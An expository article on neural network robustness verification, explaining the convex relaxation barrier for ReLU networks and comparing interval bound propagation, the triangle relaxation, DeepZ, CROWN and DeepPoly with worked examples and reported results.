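# The convex barrier of ReLU relaxations and the tightness of robustness certificates

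## What does it take to certify that a network is robust?

Neural network verification is the part of formal methods that proves statements about what a trained network can output. One such statement is local robustness, which means that no small change to a given input changes the network's answer. A robustness certificate is a proof of local robustness for one input and one limit on the size of the change. Certificates are needed because of adversarial examples, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes as inputs that are almost indistinguishable from natural data but that the network misclassifies.

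Most fast certification methods replace each nonlinear unit with a simpler, convex region that contains it. Treating the units one at a time limits how tight the bounds can be. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) named and measured this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*.

### The margin and the ball

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies an activation function. ReLU networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The definition in Bollig (2026), *Verification of Neural Networks*, also allows layers without an activation, and the last layer usually has none. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts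 the class with the highest score.

A "small change" usually means one that keeps the input inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which is the box of all inputs whose coordinates each lie within ε of the original. For an image with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a radius of 8/255 lets all the colour values change simultaneously, each by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The box only roughly approximates the set of images that look the same to a person, and Mądry and colleagues leave better notions of similarity to future work. A slightly rotated photograph can easily fall outside the box, and then the certificate does not apply.

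Write f_t for the score of the true class and f_j for the score of a rival. The margin is f_t − f_j, and the network is robust on the ball exactly when

min over x′ in the ball of [ f_t(x′) − f_j(x′) ] > 0, for every rival j.

The subtraction is linear, so a verifier can merge it into the last layer. The verifier then has to find the minimum of the altered network's single output.

### Why attacks are not enough

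The obvious way to study the minimum margin is to search for it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, starts at a random point in the ball, moves every coordinate a fixed step in the direction that increases the network's error, moves the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. The margin at each point it visits is an upper bound on the minimum. If any of these margins is negative, the attack has found an adversarial example and the network is not robust. But even a thousand positive margins don't prove that the network is robust, because the margin could still be negative at a point the attack didn't visit.

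A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images and found that the final errors clustered tightly, without outliers. They took this as evidence that gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better, but conceded that isolated worse points might exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of such a point. For one handwritten eight, 200 PGD steps with 10 restarts found only an image that the network still classified as an eight, but exhaustive search of the same ball found an image that it classified as a two.

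A certificate therefore needs a lower bound on the minimum margin. If that bound is positive, the proof is complete, even if the exact minimum is unknown.

### Why the exact minimum is out of reach

Each ReLU is either on (passing its input through) or off (returning zero). With every ReLU's state fixed, the network is an affine function, a linear function plus a constant, which is easy to minimise. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 ReLUs each. These networks are tiny compared with image classifiers, but they already have far too many possible patterns to enumerate.

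Cleverness can prune the patterns, but probably not in every case, because the problem is NP-hard. The argument of Katz and colleagues runs through 3-SAT, the classic puzzle of making a list of clauses true at once, where each clause joins three true/false variables (or their negations) with "or". Code true as 1 and false as 0. Then the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise, and it takes a single ReLU to compute. Add up these outputs for all n clauses, and the total can reach n only if some assignment satisfies the whole list. A fast and exact verifier would thus be a fast 3-SAT solver, and nobody expects one to exist.

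The original proof of NP-hardness had gaps. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction needs extra units to force each x to be near 0 or 1. Those units compute max(0, δ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + δ) for a small δ. The proof only requires the result to be between 0 and δ, which also allows x = ½. Requiring exactly δ would fix this. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired the proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved hardness for two-layer networks over any input region that contains an open set, however small, so shrinking the ball does not help in the worst case.

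Strictly, searching for a violation is in NP, while certification is in coNP. An adversarial example is short and anyone can check it by running the network, but a proof that none exists may have to cover an exponential number of cases. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem becomes polynomial when the number of ReLUs is bounded, so the difficulty depends on how many ReLUs can switch between active and inactive over the inputs being certified.

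### Sound, complete and undecided

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example within the region. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every case correctly. Papers on relaxations, such as *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024), use "complete" in a related sense, to describe a method that returns exact bounds. Every verifier must be sound, but fast ones give up completeness.

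An input can be certified, successfully attacked, or left undecided. An incomplete verifier leaves an input undecided when its bound is too weak, and a complete one does so when it runs out of time. In the annual verification competition, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided case earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). One benchmark encodes 3-SAT formulas with known answers as networks, purely to catch unsound tools.

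The undecided share can be large enough to matter. Ladner and colleagues report on two networks trained for certifiability on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks were verified at radius 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are both classified correctly and certified.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
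|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The narrower network looks more robust by almost six points. But if every undecided image turned out to be safe, the wider network would reach 74.61% and the narrower one 72.62%, so we can't tell from these figures which is more robust.

Soundness proofs for verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warns that rounding can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) misled every verifier they tested by building networks that detect the order and precision of floating-point operations in the machine they run on. Because the networks were built to do this, the result is more relevant to a malicious supplier than to an honestly trained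 classifier. Still, a certificate that assumes exact arithmetic does not fully guarantee the robustness of the deployed network.

### Minimising over a larger set

A set is convex if the straight line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A filled disc is convex, but a crescent is not, because the segment between its tips passes outside it. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. For the crescent, this is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around it, including the hollow.

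A linear program (LP) is the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints. In two dimensions, the constraints can form a polygon, and minimising the function is like drawing that polygon on a tilted board and finding its lowest point. The lowest point is at a corner, or anywhere along an edge if that edge is level. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, so it helps if a verification problem can be written as one.

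ReLUs make certification difficult because their bend at zero makes the set of values that a network can take non-convex. An outer approximation, or relaxation, replaces this true set T with a simpler set S that contains all of T and possibly more. The minimum margin over S can therefore never be higher than the minimum over T, so if the margin is positive everywhere on S, it is also positive everywhere on T, and the certificate is valid.

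Because the relaxation can underestimate the margin, the verifier may fail to certify a robust network. Suppose the true minimum margin is 0.3 and the relaxation gives −0.1. The negative margin occurs only in the added part of S, which no real input reaches, so the network is robust, but the verifier can only return "unknown". A relaxed minimum of 0.05 would have been enough to certify the network, even though it is below the true value.

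A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, because filling in the set's hollows never creates a new lowest point. Convexity itself therefore doesn't cause the loss. A verifier that used the convex hull of everything the network can do would get the exact margin, which is also why nobody can expect to compute this hull efficiently. Practical methods instead convexify small pieces of the network and combine them, and the error arises because the combined set can be larger than the full hull.

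### Bounds, layer by layer

How much error a ReLU contributes depends on the range of its input. Let l and u be its pre-activation bounds, the proven lower and upper limits on that input. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always on and copies its input. If u is at most 0, it is always off and outputs 0. In both cases the ReLU is stable and needs no approximation. If l is below 0 and u is above it, the ReLU is unstable, and the verifier must either relax it (the tightest convex region is a triangle) or split the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case. One of the competition benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses existing networks rewritten so that stable ReLUs become unstable, which makes the property harder to verify without changing the function.

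Verifiers compute these bounds layer by layer. The ball limits the inputs to the first layer, which determines which of its ReLUs are unstable and how wide their relaxations must be. These relaxations in turn limit the inputs to the second layer, and so on. Looseness accumulates because a loose bound in an early layer makes more ReLUs unstable in later ones. Computing each bound means solving a minimisation or maximisation problem of the same kind as the final one. Salman and colleagues point out that a practical network may need millions of these bounds, so there is demand for methods that take little compute.

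The cheapest is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries just a lower and an upper number for each neuron. For an affine layer z = Wx + b whose inputs lie between l and u, split the weights into a positive part W⁺ and a negative part W⁻. Then

lower bound of z = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
upper bound of z = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

The split is necessary because a negative weight swaps the ends of an interval. For example, −3x is smallest when x is largest. Gowal and colleagues use an equivalent form with the centre μ and radius r of each interval, where μ becomes Wμ + b and r becomes |W|r. A ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends gives the new interval. The computation takes about as much compute as running the network twice.

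### An example with two inputs

Consider the function

f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

on the unit square, where both inputs run from 0 to 1. If x₁ is the larger, the ReLU returns x₁ − x₂ and the sum is x₁. Otherwise the ReLU returns 0 and the sum is x₂. So f is just the maximum of the two inputs, and its true range is [0, 1]. Mao and colleagues write it as a network with two hidden neurons, a = x₁ − x₂ and b = x₂, and the output ReLU(a) + ReLU(b). The second ReLU changes nothing, because x₂ is never negative here.

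IBP first bounds the hidden neurons. It finds that *a* lies between −1 and 1 and *b* between 0 and 1, so the ReLU on *a* is unstable and the one on *b* is stable. After the ReLUs, both values lie in [0, 1]. Adding these intervals gives [0, 2], which is twice as wide as the true range.

The intervals for a and b are each exact, but IBP does not account for x₂ appearing in both. For f to equal 2, the first term would have to be 1, which happens only at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, while the second term would need x₂ = 1. The pairs (a, b) that real inputs produce form a parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). IBP replaces it with the rectangle formed by the two intervals, which has twice the area. The value 2 comes from the rectangle's corner at a = 1, b = 1, which would require x₁ = 2, outside the input square.

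Suppose we want to certify that f stays below 1.75. The margin 1.75 − f has a true minimum of 0.75, so the property holds. IBP gives a lower bound of −0.25, which leaves the case undecided.

Part of this loss is easy to avoid. Of the relaxations that Mao and colleagues consider, only IBP does not treat affine layers exactly. The others keep a = x₁ − x₂ and b = x₂ as equations, so they exclude the impossible corner, and any remaining error comes from the one unstable ReLU.

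## What is the convex hull of a ReLU?

The example f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) contains one unstable ReLU, whose input lies between −1 and 1. In general, an unstable ReLU has an input z, with pre-activation bounds l < 0 < u, and an output y. Its graph consists of two line segments, from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and from (0, 0) to (u, u). The convex hull of this graph is a triangle.

### Three inequalities

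Three linear inequalities describe the triangle:

y ≥ 0
y ≥ z
y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two hold because max(0, z) is at least as large as both 0 and z. The third puts y on or below the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). It holds because the ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above a segment that joins two of its points.

These inequalities define the hull exactly. Every point of the graph satisfies all three, and a region bounded by linear inequalities is convex, so the region contains the hull. Conversely, the region is a triangle whose corners, (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), all lie on the graph, so any convex set that contains the graph contains the whole triangle. The three inequalities also imply l ≤ z ≤ u, because the chord meets y = 0 at z = l and y = z at z = u. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives a similar proof and shows that dropping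 the third inequality would enlarge the region.

A stable ReLU needs no relaxation because its graph is a line segment, which is already convex. A verifier must handle stable ReLUs separately because the chord formula is wrong for them. With l = 1 and u = 2, for example, the formula gives y ≤ 0 at z = 1, where the ReLU returns 1.

Ehlers's *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) used these inequalities inside an exact search. A satisfiability solver fixes the on/off states of some ReLUs, and a linear program with triangles for the others checks whether any input could fit that choice. Because the triangles allow more than the real ReLUs do, if the linear program has no solution, no real input fits, and the solver can discard every way of completing the choice. Salman and colleagues credit Ehlers with the relaxation. Others, including Mao and colleagues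 and *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023), cite Wong and Kolter's *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017). That paper appeared about six months after Ehlers's and used a convex outer approximation to train provably robust classifiers.

Exact solvers based on mixed-integer programming, which allows some variables to take only whole values, arrive at the same triangle. They give each unstable ReLU a switch δ, equal to 0 when the ReLU is off and 1 when it is on. Besides y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, they require

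y ≤ uδ and y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 0 forces y = 0, and setting δ = 1 forces y = z. To get a quick bound, the solver lets δ take any value from 0 to 1. The first inequality means that δ is at least y/u. Since l is negative, the second inequality is loosest when δ is as small as possible, so y ≤ z − l + ly/u, which rearranges to the chord. Gokavarapu proves that relaxing δ this way gives exactly the triangle. With l = −1 and u = 1, δ = ½ allows y = 0.5 at z = 0, where the ReLU's actual output is 0.

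### How large is the error?

The two lower sides of the triangle coincide with the ReLU itself, so the relaxed output can be too high but never too low. At a given z, the largest possible excess is

u(z − l)/(u − l) for z ≤ 0, and −l(u − z)/(u − l) for z ≥ 0.

The first expression grows with z and the second shrinks, so the excess peaks at z = 0, where it equals

largest gap = −ul/(u − l).

The vertical line at z = 0 cuts the triangle into two smaller triangles. They share the gap as their base and have heights |l| and u, which add up to u − l. The total area is therefore half the gap times u − l, or u|l|/2.

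For l = −1 and u = 1, the gap and the area are both 0.5. Lowering l to −2 doubles the area to 1 but raises the gap by only a third, to 2/3. The gap is always smaller than both u and |l|, because 1/gap = 1/u + 1/|l|. A ReLU with l = −100 and u = 0.01 has the same area as the one on [−1, 1], but its gap is just under 0.01. So area can be a poor guide to how much a ReLU loosens the final bound.

The relaxation error also depends on the sign of the weight applied to the ReLU's output y. If y enters the margin directly with a positive weight, a linear program that minimises the margin pushes y down to the lower boundary of the triangle, which is the true ReLU, so this ReLU adds no error. If the weight is negative, the program pushes y up to the chord. In deeper networks, one output usually feeds many neurons with weights of both signs, so both the lower boundary and the chord can affect the bound.

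In the two-input example, the chord gives

f ≤ x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2.

On the unit square, the right-hand side is largest at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where it equals 1.5, the upper bound that Mao and colleagues report for the triangle. The ReLU's input at that corner is 0, and the bound exceeds the true value of 1 by the gap of 0.5. The lower bound of 0 is exact. The triangle proves that f < 1.75, which IBP left undecided because it could only show that f is at most 2.

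### How loose bounds enlarge the triangle

If a verifier uses looser values of l and u, the new triangle contains the old one, since it is the hull of a longer piece of the same graph. A stable ReLU may also become unstable. Both effects can appear when the example has a second layer that computes ReLU(1.25 − f), because the error in the bounds on f determines the size of that layer's triangle.

| Source of the bounds on f | Range of f | Range of 1.25 − f | Largest gap | Area |
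|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | [0, 1] | [0.25, 1.25] | none (stable) | 0 |
| Triangle | [0, 1.5] | [−0.25, 1.25] | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| IBP | [0, 2] | [−0.75, 1.25] | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The new ReLU is always on, but neither relaxation is tight enough to prove this. The resulting error would add to the original one in any later layer.

In wide layers the growth can be much faster. Under IBP, if a neuron has 100 inputs, each with an interval 0.1 too wide and a weight of size 0.5, the neuron's own interval is 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 too wide. Salman and colleagues warn that this accumulation can be a problem for very deep or recurrent networks.

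Ehlers reduces the growth by computing the bounds in rounds. Interval arithmetic gives the initial l and u for every neuron, which define the first triangles. The verifier then minimises and maximises each neuron's value over the resulting linear program, builds smaller triangles from the new bounds, and can repeat the process. Each round requires solving two linear programs per neuron. In the table, one round moves the second ReLU from the IBP row to the triangle row. Further rounds would not help here, because the first ReLU's bounds of −1 and 1 are already exact. Ehlers also adds the condition the solver is checking, such as the existence of a misclassified input. The bounds then need to hold only for inputs that could violate the property, which can make them tighter.

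The same difficulty arises when a trained network replaces a complicated function inside a larger optimisation problem. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) reports that removing weights from a network systematically tightens its pre-activation bounds, and explains the benefit as less "vertical slack" in each ReLU. In *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, Tsay (2026) trained networks with penalties on wide intervals, unstable neurons and the error of the relaxation itself. This made exact optimisation over the networks up to four orders of magnitude faster, with competitive accuracy. These were regression networks, not classifiers. The penalties also reduced the number of unstable ReLUs, so smaller triangles may not explain all of the speed-up.

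### From one ReLU to a whole layer

Suppose a layer has n ReLUs and its input vector can be anywhere in the box l_i ≤ z_i ≤ u_i. Salman and colleagues prove that the convex hull of the whole layer is no tighter than n separate triangles. The hull is the product of the triangles, meaning that a combination of inputs and outputs belongs to it exactly when each pair (z_i, y_i) lies in its own triangle. Their result covers any layer in which no two outputs share an input, including max-pooling over windows that do not overlap.

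Two ReLUs are enough to see why. Any point P in the first triangle is a weighted average of points P₁, P₂, … on the first ReLU's graph, with weights α₁, α₂, … . Any point Q in the second triangle is likewise a weighted average of points Q₁, Q₂, … on the second ReLU's graph, with weights β₁, β₂, … . So (P, Q) is the average of all the pairs (P_i, Q_j) with weights α_iβ_j. In a box, the first input can take any value in its range regardless of the second, so every pair is a possible state of the layer. The hull must therefore contain (P, Q).

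The argument fails for real layers because their pre-activations do not fill the box. All the neurons in a layer compute their pre-activations from the same previous vector, so these values depend on each other. In the two-input example, a = x₁ − x₂ and b = x₂ fill only a parallelogram inside the box. If 500 neurons received the same two inputs, their pre-activations would form at most a two-dimensional sheet in a 500-dimensional box.

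A linear program with triangles allows only pairs (a, b) inside the parallelogram, but it does not link c, the output of the ReLU on a, to the value of b. The triangle allows c = 0.5 at a = 0 because this is the average of two real states, a = −1 with c = 0 and a = 1 with c = 1. On the unit square, a = −1 requires b = 1 and a = 1 requires b = 0, so the average of the two states has b = 0.5, which gives f = b + c = 1. The program instead combines c = 0.5 with b = 1 and gets f = 1.5. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) explains that the shape of the set of possible inputs enters this kind of formulation only through the bounds on each pre-activation.

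### The ReLU, the layer and the network

The phrase "optimal convex relaxation" can refer to three objects. The triangle is the hull of one ReLU over its input interval. The layer hull is the joint hull of a layer's inputs and outputs, over the inputs that can actually reach the layer. The network hull is the hull of the whole graph, from the network's input to its output. Salman and colleagues call a relaxation optimal if it is optimal for a single nonlinear layer over a box. For a ReLU layer, that relaxation is the product of the triangles.

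In the two-input example, the layer hull excludes the false combination of b = 1 and c = 0.5 and gives the exact maximum of 1. It does not always do so well. Mao and colleagues construct a network on the square where both inputs run from −1 to 1. Its first hidden layer computes

s = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and t = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the rest of the network computes |s − 1| + |t − 1|, using two ReLUs for each absolute value. The reachable pairs (s, t) form a small triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two thin spikes along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The network's true minimum over these pairs is 1. The midpoint between the tips of the spikes is (1, 1), which no input produces but which every convex set containing the reachable pairs must include. At that point the rest of the network returns 0.

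A method that relaxes one layer at a time cannot correct this in later layers, because the constraints it adds there do not shrink the set of values already allowed for s and t.

| Relaxation | Upper bound on max(x₁, x₂) | Lower bound on the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 1.5 | 0 |
| Layer hulls | 1 | 0 |
| Network hull | 1 (exact) | 1 (exact) |

The second network also has a practical complication that the first doesn't. An affine map turns the input box into a convex set, so a verifier can describe the inputs to the first ReLU layer exactly. The inputs to later layers generally form a non-convex set like the one with spikes, so a layer-by-layer method has to work with a convex region around it.

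Using the exact convex hull of each ReLU does not guarantee the exact convex hull of the whole network, because convexifying constraints separately and then combining them can be weaker than convexifying their combination. Suppose a number must be either 0 or 2 and must also equal 1. No such number exists, but the convex hull of {0, 2} is the interval from 0 to 2, which contains 1, so the two conditions no longer conflict after relaxation.

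The network hull avoids this loss by convexifying only at the end, so its bounds are always exact. Gokavarapu writes a network's graph as a union of polyhedra (regions with flat sides), one for each on/off pattern of the ReLUs, and the hull has to enclose them all. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) write in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* that finding the tightest relaxation of an entire network is "no easier than the original verification problem".

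## How do DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly trade tightness for speed?

A verifier that uses triangles has to solve a linear program for every bound it computes, and a large network may need millions of bounds. In 2018 and 2019, several research groups published methods that avoid this by making the region around each ReLU somewhat larger than the triangle, so that a series of matrix multiplications can replace the solver.

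### One line below and one above

The triangle has one upper side, the chord, but two lower sides, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. The two lower sides make the solver necessary. Suppose a verifier has to minimise y₁ + y₂, the sum of two ReLU outputs. The lowest value the triangle allows for each output is 0 where z is negative and z where it is positive. Which of these applies depends on the network input that minimises the sum, and that input isn't known in advance.

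Using only one lower line per ReLU, y ≥ αz for some fixed slope α between 0 and 1, avoids this problem. The bound is valid because αz never exceeds max(0, z). At the minimum, an output with a positive coefficient equals its lower line and an output with a negative coefficient equals its upper line, whatever the input is. The verifier can therefore replace y with a known linear expression in z without first finding the minimising input.

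If a verifier kept both lower sides when substituting, each output in the sum could become either 0 or z. A sum of p outputs with positive coefficients would then have 2ᵖ lower bounds, and their number would multiply again in the previous layer. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) gives this exponential growth as the reason its verifier, DeepPoly, keeps only one lower line.

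Under mild conditions, substitution returns the same bound as an LP solver given the same two lines per neuron, according to Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*. So for given l and u, any loss of tightness compared with the triangle comes from giving up one of its lower sides.

### Backward substitution

To find a lower bound on some quantity, such as a margin, the verifier first writes it as a linear expression in the outputs of the last ReLU layer. It then works towards the input:

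1. Replace each ReLU output that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and each one that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. A stable ReLU becomes z or 0, with no error.
2. Replace each pre-activation z with its definition in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and collect the terms.
3. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is an expression a·x + c that is never above the original quantity anywhere in the ball. Its minimum needs no search. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, each coordinate can move independently, so each one moves by ε in the direction that lowers the expression:

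minimum = a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + … ).

For an upper bound, the verifier swaps the two kinds of line and adds the last term instead of subtracting it. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced this procedure as CROWN, with a similar closed formula for balls in other norms. DeepPoly does the same for ReLU networks.

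An example from Singh and colleagues shows why collecting terms matters. Let both inputs run from −1 to 1, and let

p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Both pre-activations lie between −2 and 2, so the upper line of each ReLU is z/2 + 1. Substituting gives

p + q ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x₂ terms cancel. IBP uses only the fact that p and q each lie between 0 and 2, so its upper bound is 4, whereas the true maximum is 2.

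The lower bound on p − q uses lines of both kinds. The coefficient of p is positive, so p becomes its lower line, here with slope 0. The coefficient of q is negative, so q becomes its upper line:

p − q ≥ 0 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − 1 ≥ −2.

This bound is exact, since p − q equals −2 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1.

The same cancellation helps at the output. In the full example, the network has a second ReLU layer and two class scores, which DeepPoly bounds by [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. These intervals only guarantee a margin of at least 1 − 2 = −1, which is too weak to certify the network. Substituting backwards from the difference of the scores gives a margin of at least 1, which certifies it.

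### The price of a bound

Carrying one expression back through m layers of n neurons takes about mn² multiplications, roughly as many as running the network once. But the upper line of an unstable ReLU depends on its input bounds l and u, so the verifier must first bound every neuron in every earlier layer, each with its own backward pass. With mn neurons, the total work grows as m²n³, the figure Zhang and colleagues give for CROWN.

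For a network with m layers of n neurons each, IBP computes all its bounds in about mn² operations. Doubling the depth doubles the work for IBP and quadruples it for CROWN. Doubling the width multiplies the work by four for IBP and by eight for CROWN. For a network with 7 layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN needs several thousand times as many operations as IBP.

An LP verifier has to solve two linear programs per neuron to get the tightest possible l and u. On networks small enough for the comparison, Zhang and colleagues found this to be orders of magnitude slower than CROWN. Backward substitution also runs very quickly on graphics processors (GPUs) because it consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, whereas LP solvers are hard to run in parallel.

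To save time, DeepPoly can also stop substituting a few layers back and insert the interval bounds it has already computed there, or do the full substitution only for selected neurons. Both shortcuts can loosen the bounds. In the example above, stopping at p and q would give an upper bound of 4, the same as IBP.

### Which lower line?

The chord is the tightest valid upper line, because any valid upper line must lie on or above the ReLU at both l and u, and therefore on or above the chord everywhere between them. So DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly all use the chord as the upper line and differ in the lower line.

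DeepZ, from Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, uses a lower line parallel to the chord:

uz/(u − l) ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Fast-Lin, which Weng and colleagues published in the same year, does the same. The region between the lines is a parallelogram of width u − l. Its height is −ul/(u − l) everywhere, equal to the triangle's maximum height, so its area is u|l|, twice that of the triangle.

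DeepZ needs parallel lines because of how it stores its bounds. It describes each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1 that different neurons can share. The set of values that such expressions can take together is a zonotope. An affine layer turns these expressions into others of the same kind, without error. For an unstable ReLU, DeepZ writes

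y = λz + μ + με_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

where ε_new is a fresh noise symbol. The new symbol can shift y by the same amount at every z, so the upper and lower boundaries have to be parallel. Singh and colleagues prove that this slope gives the smallest parallelogram. With a smaller λ, the area would be (1 − λ)u(u − l), and with a larger one it would be λ|l|(u − l). The first expression falls as λ rises and the second grows, so the minimum is where they meet, at u/(u − l).

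DeepZ works forwards from the input, so it can be followed by hand on the earlier example f = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On the unit square, x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂. The ReLU's input is 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂, which lies between −1 and 1, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25. Adding up the terms gives

f = 0.75 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃,

which ranges from 0 to 1.5, the same interval that the triangle gives. Fast-Lin reaches its bounds by substitution instead, but the two methods are equally precise on fully connected ReLU networks.

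CROWN and DeepPoly give up the parallel lines. As the lower line they take either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ z, whichever leaves the smaller region. Choosing slope 0 adds a piece of area u²/2 to the triangle, and choosing slope 1 adds a piece of area l²/2. The total area is then

min(u, |l|)(u − l)/2.

The rule amounts to slope 1 if u is larger than |l| and slope 0 if it is smaller. The two papers differ only when u and |l| are equal, where CROWN uses slope 1 and DeepPoly uses slope 0. With slope 1, the relaxed output can be as low as l, even though a real ReLU never returns a negative number.

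| l and u | Triangle | CROWN, DeepPoly | DeepZ, Fast-Lin | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −2 and 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| −10 and 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 10 | 11 |

The IBP column gives the area of the rectangle with z between l and u and y between 0 and u. As the interval becomes more lopsided, the ratio of the CROWN region's area to the triangle's approaches 1, but the DeepZ region always has twice the triangle's area.

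### A smaller area can give a worse bound

Consider g(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x for x between −1 and 1. This function equals |x|/2, so its true minimum is 0. With a lower line of slope α, substitution gives

g(x) ≥ αx − 0.5x = (α − 0.5)x ≥ −|α − 0.5|.

DeepZ uses slope α = 0.5 here and gets the exact minimum, while CROWN and DeepPoly use slope 0 or 1 and get −0.5. The regions for all three slopes have an area of 1, so the area rule can't be used to identify 0.5 as the right slope.

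On an interval not centered on zero, the smaller region can give a looser bound. For ReLU(x) − x/3 with x between −2 and 1, the true minimum is again 0. DeepZ gives a lower bound of exactly 0 with a region of area 2, while CROWN and DeepPoly give −1/3 with a region of area 1.5.

A slower method can also return a looser bound than IBP, the fastest one. For ReLU(x) alone on [−1, 1], IBP and a lower line of slope 0 both give the exact minimum of 0, while DeepZ gives −0.5 and a lower line of slope 1 gives −1.

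The area rule treats every point of the region equally, but the final bound depends only on the points where the margin is lowest. The weights of the later layers determine where those points are, and the area rule doesn't use these weights.

### What the early verifiers could certify

The first experiments mostly used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest radius each method could certify against one randomly chosen wrong class, averaged over 100 test images. They found this radius by binary search, recomputing all the bounds at each trial radius. CROWN certified larger radii than Fast-Lin but took longer. On an MNIST network with 4 layers of 1,024 neurons, the average ℓ∞ radius rose from 0.00823 to 0.00997 and the average time from 1.5 to 3.6 seconds. On a CIFAR-10 network with 7 such layers, the radius rose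 from 0.00134 to 0.00169 and the time from 9 to 17 seconds. CROWN could also bound a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core.

These gains of 21% and 26% came only from letting the lower slope differ from the upper one. The radii were still tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.00169 is less than half of one of the 255 steps in a colour value.

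DeepPoly proved clearly more robustness properties than DeepZ on fully connected ReLU networks with ordinary training. At radius 0.01 on MNIST, Singh and colleagues report that DeepPoly proved 69% of the properties of a network with 1,810 hidden units, and DeepZ 46%. For a network with 4,106 hidden units, the figures were 79% and 58%. Despite its better choice of line, DeepPoly was up to four times faster than DeepZ on these networks.

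On large convolutional networks, the picture was different:

| Network | Radius | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 34,688 hidden units | 0.1 | 97% in 5 s | 97% in 50 s |
| MNIST, 34,688 hidden units | 0.2 | 79% in 7 s | 78% in 61 s |
| MNIST, 34,688 hidden units | 0.3 | 37% in 17 s | 43% in 88 s |
| MNIST, 88,500 hidden units | 0.1 | 97% in 133 s | 97% in 400 s |
| CIFAR-10, 62,464 hidden units | 0.006 | 50% in 39 s | 52% in 322 s |
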